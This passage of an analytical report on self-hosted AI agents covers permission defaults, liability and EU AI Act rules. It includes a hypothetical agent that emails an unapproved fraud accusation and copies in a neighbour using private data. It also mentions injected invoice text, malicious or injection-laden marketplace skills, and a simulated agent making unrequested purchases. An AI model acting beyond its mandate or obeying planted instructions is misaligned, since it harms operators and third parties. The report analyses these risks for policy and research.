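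The analyst could also see dozens of uses for the agent at work, so the same person can want broad access in one setting and not in another. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 203 Americans decided which data an imagined assistant could share with which app. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that people differed widely from one another, and that the same person would share their location with one app but not with another. Hardly any request got the same answer from everyone. If so, there is no single answer to what people choose, even for one person.

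Early adopters can still indicate what later users will want. The students agreed strongly that OpenClaw had potential for normal users (4.70 out of 5) and that they would use it in future "with right safeguards" (4.45). But they tended to agree that they would be comfortable with it only in a sandbox or another low-risk setting (4.00). They expected people like them to want such an agent, but not necessarily with the permissions the first users had.

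### Wide reach and action without approval

So far, "broad, lightly supervised" has combined two preferences that a person can hold separately. One is for *wide reach*, which means that the agent can access many files, accounts and devices. The other is for *action without approval*, which means that the agent can use this access without asking.

In the boiler invoice example, the operator may be happy for the agent to search every folder, because they can't remember where the invoice is and a search changes nothing. They may still want the agent to ask before it pays the bill or complains to the plumber.

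| | The agent acts without asking | The agent asks before irreversible acts |
|---|---|---|
| Wide reach | It finds the invoice and pays it | It finds the invoice and shows the payment before making it |
| Narrow reach | It can reorganise one folder of recipes as it likes | It can reorganise the recipes but asks before it deletes any |

A default OpenClaw installation on an everyday computer belongs in the upper left cell. Operators have to change the settings to move it to the upper right cell, and OpenClaw's usual approval prompts cover unlisted shell commands in general rather than irreversible acts specifically. Some users who seem to have chosen to let the agent act without approval may therefore have chosen only to give it wide access to their computer.

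In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people to state both preferences. Thirty-five Americans from outside the software industry each set rules for when an agent could spend money, send or publish something, delete something, or read private information. For each kind of action, they could allow it, require the agent to ask first, or forbid it.

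| Kind of action | Allow | Ask | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading private information | 2 | 23 | 10 |
| All four kinds together | 10 | 114 | 16 |

Only 10 of the 140 rules let the agent act without asking, while 114 gave it access but left the decision to the user. People were most likely to refuse access entirely for private information, which a default OpenClaw agent can read freely.

Their later behaviour makes the result harder to interpret. All 35 then supervised the agent through a simulated day in which it tried seven things nobody had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. When their own rules required the agent to ask before taking these actions, they approved 133 of 199 requests, or 67 percent. Another group, which had to decide on every action, approved 40 percent of the same seven. Of the 23 people whose rules made the agent ask before reading private messages, 17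 allowed it, although this was not part of the task.

These participants usually said yes when asked, so their agents did largely what a broad, lightly supervised agent would have done. That doesn't support the inference, because people who approve most requests may still want to be asked. The participants were also using a simulation with no real money or messages, so a mistaken approval had no consequences for them.

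Someone who turns off prompts may still want control. Ma and colleagues distinguish a *gate*, a limit the user sets once, from a *record*, which the user can check afterwards, and a *request*, which interrupts the work and needs an answer. An operator who runs OpenClaw without prompts has removed requests, but may still want a gate that stops the agent from sending anything to a new address.

### Two groups with opposite defaults

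Researchers could use an experiment to separate users' preferences from the effect of the default. Suppose they randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups and give everyone the same agent. By default, the agent acts without approval prompts in the first group and with them in the second, and users in either group can change the setting. After three months, the researchers check which setting each person has.

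| Invented result | Default: no prompts | Default: prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts without prompts | 85% | 25% |
| Agent asks for approval | 15% | 75% |

In the first group, 85 percent of people chose an agent that doesn't ask, while in the second, 75 percent chose one that does. Someone who saw only one group could report its result as what people choose in general. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the two groups should want much the same things.

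Now assume that nobody switches against their own preference. In the second group, 25 percent turned the prompts off, so 25 percent of people choose no prompts. In the first group, 15 percent turned them on, so 15 percent choose prompts. The remaining 60 percent keep whatever they are given:

100 − 25 − 15 = 60

The same 60 percent who keep the default account for the whole gap between 85 and 25 percent. That share is a minimum, because a few people may change every setting they find and so count as switchers in both groups. If 5 percent do this, only 20 percent really choose no prompts, 10 percent choose prompts, and 65 percent keep the default.

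The example doesn't show what the 60 percent would want if they thought about it. They may be indifferent, not know about the setting, or trust the developers. The share of people who prefer no prompts could therefore be from 25 to 85 percent. Among those who did choose, 25 out of 40, or 62.5 percent, preferred no prompts. That figure may not apply to everyone, because people who change settings may differ from people who don't. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020) develop this reasoning in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* and show that an estimate for the whole population needs evidence on how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the default.

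### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent as a comparison

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent look a little like the two groups, because they do much the same job but only Hermes Agent checks dangerous commands by default. Researchers could fill in a table like the one above if they knew how many users of each agent had changed that default.

However, people pick the agent themselves, so its settings can reflect what they prefer. Suppose, in another invented case, that 600 of 1,000 people like agents that act unprompted and install OpenClaw for that reason. The other 400 want some checks and install Hermes Agent. Nobody needs to change the settings, so every OpenClaw agent runs without checks and every Hermes agent runs with them. But the settings would look the same if the 1,000 people had no opinion about approval and installed whatever a friend recommended, and then they would show only what the developers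 chose.

The two programs also differ in reputation, memory features and company backing, any of which could attract different people. And their defaults differ less than in the example, because Hermes Agent checks only the commands on its danger list.

Claude Code may offer a better comparison, because Anthropic changed its default from manual approval to an automatic reviewer in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic could compare people who signed up in the weeks before the change with those who signed up just after it, much as Madrian and Shea compared employees. The product would be nearly the same for both groups, and few people would have chosen their sign-up date because of the default. The study would show how many users keep the default they are given, although it would cover a vendor product in which the alternative to manual approval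 is an automatic reviewer rather than no review at all.

### What data would decide the matter

Researchers could test the second premise by collecting settings from people who agree to share them. The records would need to cover the approval mode, the sandbox, the shared folders and the rights of each connected account, but not the user's files or messages. The settings would still be sensitive, since an attacker could use them to find easy targets, so researchers would have to protect them well. Volunteers might also be more careful than other operators.

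To test whether people choose their settings, researchers would also need the date of every change after installation. An operator who turned on prompts, answered them for a month and then turned them off has made a much more informed choice than one who never saw a prompt. The records should include what happened just before each change, such as a failed task, a high bill or an email the agent should not have sent.

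Only randomised defaults could show whether users keep a setting because they prefer it or because it was the default. An installer could randomly assign volunteers to default settings with wide or narrow access and, independently, with or without prompts before irreversible actions, creating four groups. A fifth group would have to choose both settings without a default, like the third group in the organ donation study. The researchers would need to recruit people who would not have installed an agent on their own, and give them enough help that the difficulty of sandboxing doesn't determine the result. They would also have to protect participants in the less restricted groups, for instance with backups and a spending limit.

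The inference would be supported if, after several months, most people in all five groups were using wide reach and no prompts, including those who started with narrow reach and prompts. If most settled on wide reach but kept prompts for irreversible acts, the inference would be right about reach but wrong about supervision. If the four groups with defaults still differed almost as much as on the first day, their settings would mainly reflect the installer's defaults.

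## Who is responsible, and which rules apply, when there is no vendor

An operator asks a default OpenClaw agent over Telegram to "sort out" an overcharge on the boiler invoice. Without anyone's approval, the agent emails the plumber from the operator's address and calls the bill fraudulent. It also copies in a neighbour, because it found a letter on the disk about the neighbour's plan to hire the same plumber. The neighbour cancels the job, and the plumber wants to know who will pay for the lost work.

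With a vendor product, the plumber could at least argue that the vendor decided what the agent could do without asking. With this self-hosted agent, several parties supplied the parts, and only the operator combined them.

### Who could answer for the email

| Party | What it controls | What it can know | What it disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The request, settings, accounts and choice of skills | Everything in the transcript, but usually only afterwards | Nothing in writing, though the operator can say they never saw the email |
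| OpenClaw's maintainers and foundation | The code, the defaults and the warnings | Flaws that people report, but not what one copy does at home | Warranty and liability, through the MIT licence, and attacks that only mislead the model |
| Author of a skill | The skill's instructions and code | What the skill is for, but not which accounts it will be used with | Whatever the skill's licence excludes |
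| Model provider | The model's training, the customer's account and the usage policy | The request and the draft email, but not whether the operator wanted it sent | Uses that break its policy, which are the customer's breach |
| Hosting company, if the operator rents a server | The server | Payments, traffic and complaints, but rarely the content | What customers run on its machines |

Who is at fault depends on why the agent wrote the email. If the model interpreted "sort out" too broadly, it is hard to blame anyone much besides the operator, who gave a vague order to an agent that could send mail unasked.

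The instruction to copy in everyone concerned might instead have come from a skill for handling complaints. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* points out that third-party skills extend the system's trust boundary, because they let an outsider's instructions influence what the agent does with the operator's permissions. Whoever wrote the skill shares the blame, but may be known only by a username, with no address.

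If hidden text in the invoice prompted the email, whoever planted it is responsible. OpenClaw's developers would close a security report about this because the text didn't bypass any security barrier. They would accept the report if the operator had turned on approval prompts and a flaw had let the email through anyway. Such a flaw would be the strongest basis for holding the maintainers responsible, but the MIT licence supplies the software "as is" and excludes their liability. Because the plumber never accepted that licence, it may not block a claim by the plumber. The plumber would still have to show that the volunteers and foundation behind OpenClaw owed a duty of care to a stranger.

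The plumber also can't tell which of these things happened, because the only full record is the transcript on the operator's disk.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that by mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed a law specifically on liability for what autonomous agents do. Existing law on negligence, contracts and defective products applies by analogy, with inconsistent results. The guide advises practitioners to assume that whoever deploys the agent will be liable unless a contract provides otherwise. Although this is only a forecast, it is probably right about the boiler email, because the operator owned the account, made the request and could have required approval. Holding the operator liable seems harsher when that person accepted every default in a five-minute installation.

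Product liability law will probably not help the plumber, who lost a customer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost private data, but not for lost business. It counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity, which probably describes OpenClaw. Nous Research would find that exemption harder to use because it sells paid plans alongside Hermes Agent.

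### Two exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one exemption for free software and another for private use. Both have limits, so they don't necessarily put a hobbyist's OpenClaw outside the law altogether.

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as harmful manipulation. Article 50 requires transparency and covers systems that interact directly with people, so an agent that writes to plumbers loses the exemption. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists three more exemptions, in Articles 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6), which mainly help suppliers of open components and open models.

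Article 2(10) of the EU AI Act exempts people who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from the duties of a *deployer*, the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The exemption doesn't cover the *provider*, who develops a system and releases it under their own name, even free of charge.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that the wording of both exemptions is unchanged from 2024. The main change delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026, with a limited exception.

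#### An AI label on the email

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, now provide some. Under these guidelines, an agent that manages correspondence, makes bookings or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. An email could carry an AI label at the top, but a vague word like "assistant" is not enough.

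With a label, the neighbour would have known that software had written the accusation and might have phoned the operator before cancelling, but the email would still have been sent.

The Commission makes an exception for text that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main correspondent. Having the option to review it is not enough. The email needs a label under the default settings, but it probably wouldn't have needed one if the operator had turned on an approval prompt, read the draft and sent it.

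It is less clear who has to build the label in. The OpenClaw Foundation releases the software under its own name, which suggests that it is the provider. But OpenClaw needs a separate model to work, and the European Commission exempts open-source components that are not themselves AI systems. The foundation could argue that it publishes a component and that the operator completes the system by connecting Claude or a local model.

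*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the Act's separation of provider and deployer no longer holds in such cases. Its example is a deployer who takes an open-weight model, wraps it in a program that calls it repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. An OpenClaw installation is much the same. If the operator became the provider by assembling the parts, the personal-use exemption would not apply, because it covers only deployers. A hobbyist would then have more duties than someone who uses a finished product, which the lawmakers can hardly have wanted.

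The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* doesn't settle who is responsible or which rules apply when there is no vendor. The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions broad enough to cover agents, but calls its views on agents preliminary. Its July guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

Even if a foundation built in a perfect label, anyone could edit the code to remove it. The provider is responsible for the system as it released it, and a private operator who deletes the label has no duty as a deployer to put it back. The plumber could therefore receive an unlabelled email without the foundation or the operator clearly breaking the rule.

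#### Where personal use ends

The exemption does not cover any activity that regularly earns money. An operator who uses one agent to answer relatives and customers of a small photography business is a private user when it answers relatives and a deployer when it answers customers, even though both sets of messages go through the same gateway.

The personal-use exemption was narrower in the draft guidelines than in the final version. According to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, a person who criticised a local politician by sharing a deepfake on social media would not have been exempt under the draft. The final version lists, as personal use, deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media, without that restriction. Other laws still apply to personal use, and a false accusation of fraud can be defamatory whether or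 not the AI Act covers the person who sent it.

### When a company installs the same software

A company that uses OpenClaw for its business is a deployer, and employees who follow the company's instructions are not separate deployers. If the company builds its own agent from OpenClaw and a model and runs it under its own name, it is probably also a provider and must build in the disclosure itself. Customers who receive the agent's emails need this notice, but trained staff who know they are using an AI system do not.

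The rules also depend on what the agent is used for. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An OpenClaw agent that finds invoices would normally not be high-risk. The same agent becomes high-risk if the personnel department uses it to rank job applicants, and from December 2027 the company will then have to meet much stricter requirements.

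*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. Those gaps are large with OpenClaw because the model provider receives the text but can't inspect the permissions, while the foundation knows the code but sees neither the text nor the permissions. A company can narrow the gaps with contracts, logs and its own security staff, but a private operator has to accept the provider's standard terms and may never read the transcript.

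An employee who connects a private copy of OpenClaw to a work mailbox is harder to classify. The activity is professional, so the exemption doesn't apply, but the employer may not know that the agent exists. Under the Commission's definition, a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to use the system, so an employer that never made this decision may not be a deployer. Its customers will still hold it responsible for their data. The simplest protection for an employer is to forbid such installations, as the Chinese authorities did on a much larger scale.

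### China restricted some users and subsidised developers

In March 2026, the Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. They cited security concerns, such as data leaks and unauthorised deletions, and excessive energy use.

Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres were trying to build an industry around the software, for example with the subsidies in Shenzhen and Wuxi.

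These policies conflict less than they seem to. A city can want start-ups that sell agents but not want agents in its tax office. The national restriction also did not depend on a vendor, because the authorities directed it at organisations that own their computers, can inspect them and can discipline their staff. The same restriction would be nearly impossible to enforce in private homes.

In April, China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) was still describing the surge as a shift towards autonomous systems that would reshape competition between cloud companies. By September the craze was over. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes a Chinese technology outlet that called OpenClaw a "relic of the past", and reports that the United States by then had more OpenClaw installations than China. The article attributes the decline to software that was hard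 to use and tokens that were expensive, rather than to the restrictions. No figures show how well state companies obeyed the restrictions.

Most other official responses have been warnings, such as IMDA's in Singapore. Li and colleagues found no publicly confirmed formal review of OpenClaw in any of several jurisdictions. They also note that the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has no guidance specific to agents.

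### One copy of OpenClaw, three classifications

Lawmakers could also regulate agents by how independently they act. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that developers should build powerful AI as tools for people and not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Rules would be stricter for systems with more of these properties.

Li and colleagues grade autonomy alone, on a scale adapted from the think tank Interface:

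- **L1:** the user must explicitly instruct every action.
- **L2:** the agent proposes actions and a person approves each one.
- **L3:** the agent acts by itself within a scope set in advance.
- **L4:** the agent breaks down complex goals and carries them out from start to finish.
- **L5:** the agent runs continuously without human oversight.

They place OpenClaw at L2 or L4, reasoning that its developers designed it for users to approve each action but many users choose "allow always". But the default settings require no approval for shell commands, so an untouched installation is closer to L4, and the operator has to change the settings to bring it down to L2.

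The settings can move the same copy across most of the scale.

| Configuration | What the operator sets up | Level | What happens to the boiler complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only in a container | One shared folder that the agent can read but not change, with no shell, browser or mail login | L1 if only changes count as actions, L3 if reading counts too | The agent finds the invoice and suggests a complaint in the chat |
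| Approval for every outward act | A mail login that the agent can use only after a prompt, with local work unprompted | L2 for sending, L3 for local work | The agent shows the email and waits |
| Full access on a schedule | The default permissions, a mail login and an hourly job | L4, or L5 if nobody checks on it | The agent sends the email, possibly while the operator is asleep |

The middle configuration takes the most work. OpenClaw's usual approval prompts cover only shell commands, so the operator would have to remove the browser and messaging tools, list the local commands that may run freely, and require approval for the rest.

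The first configuration is the safest of the three, but it can rank higher on the scale than the second because the scale measures how often a person decides, not what the agent could damage if that person decides badly. A law that banned everything above L2 might forbid an agent from searching a single folder by itself but allow one with the operator's bank login, as long as it asked first.

*Mind The Gap* goes further and calls the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" a misunderstanding, because autonomy "is not a 'level' or a slider". This is too strong, since OpenClaw's `mode` setting is very like a slider for shell commands. But an agent can have one setting for commands, another for messages and a third for a paired laptop, so a single grade for the whole agent leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know.

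All three agents run the same release, so a regulator who examined only the code could not tell them apart. The regulator could grade the software by the most permissive settings it allows, but this would put Claude Code and Codex in the same class as OpenClaw, because Claude Code and Codex users can turn off the approval prompts. Grading each installation would be more accurate but would require inspecting computers in people's homes.

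Grading the default settings looks like the most practical option. The defaults are public, the developers can change them in one release, and they determine what happens on the computers of people who never open the settings. Such a rule would mostly protect careless and inexperienced operators, since anyone who wants an agent that acts unprompted could still turn that on.

### Would stricter vendors push people to self-hosting?

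If a law applied only to vendors, people who disliked the new limits could install OpenClaw instead, and the law would not cover their settings. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured such a shift. Researchers would need figures on self-hosting in a country from before and after it tightened the rules for vendor products.

The closest evidence concerns restrictions set by a vendor. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, describes reports that firms including Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude despite Anthropic's ban on users in China. So determined customers look for ways around a limit, but these firms were trying to reach the same vendor's model, which is different from giving up on vendors.

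Capelouto's account of China gives a reason to expect a smaller shift. If difficulty and token costs drove away people who were enthusiastic in March, they would probably also put off many people who were merely annoyed by an extra prompt in Claude. OpenClaw 2.0 has since made installation easier, but tokens still cost money.

The opposing argument is that rules can still apply to the companies a self-hosted agent depends on. The evidence is strongest for model providers, which cut off OpenClaw users or changed their prices several times in 2026. EU law already regulates model providers in this way to some extent. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can help decide whether it counts as a model with *systemic risk*, and its provider must then manage risks that include its use in agents. An operator in Lyon who connects OpenClaw to such a model benefits from those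 duties even if no authority ever examines OpenClaw. The workarounds that Chang describes show that this control is incomplete.

Governments could also reach many operators through hosting companies, because the market is concentrated. In the CyberDesserts count from March, three Chinese cloud companies hosted about half of all the exposed gateways. There is no sign that any government has tried to use them this way. EU transparency rules place few obligations on companies that only host or transmit other people's AI content. The Commission doesn't consider them deployers and merely encourages them to preserve labels.

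The evidence on marketplaces is mixed. Li and colleagues report that a single attacker was behind 354 of the 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, so removing one publisher can eliminate many of them. After the discovery, OpenClaw began checking skills with the malware scanner VirusTotal, and users could report suspicious ones. But a scanner looks for harmful code, and a skill can also cause harm through instructions in plain English. In April an independent assessment rated only 47 percent of more than 40,000 skills as safe and found text that could be used for prompt injection in 36 percent. Skills with such text are a much broader category than malicious skills, so the assessment doesn't show that the checks failed, but there was clearly still a lot of work to do.

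CertiK, a security company, proposed that skills should declare in advance which resources they need, as Android apps do. A marketplace could refuse skills without a declaration, and the harness could enforce the declared limits. Li and colleagues found no agent framework with this built in.

None of these controls applies to an operator who runs an open-weight model on a home computer with skills copied from a friend. If that agent emails a plumber, the mail provider can close the account, and the plumber can still sue the operator.
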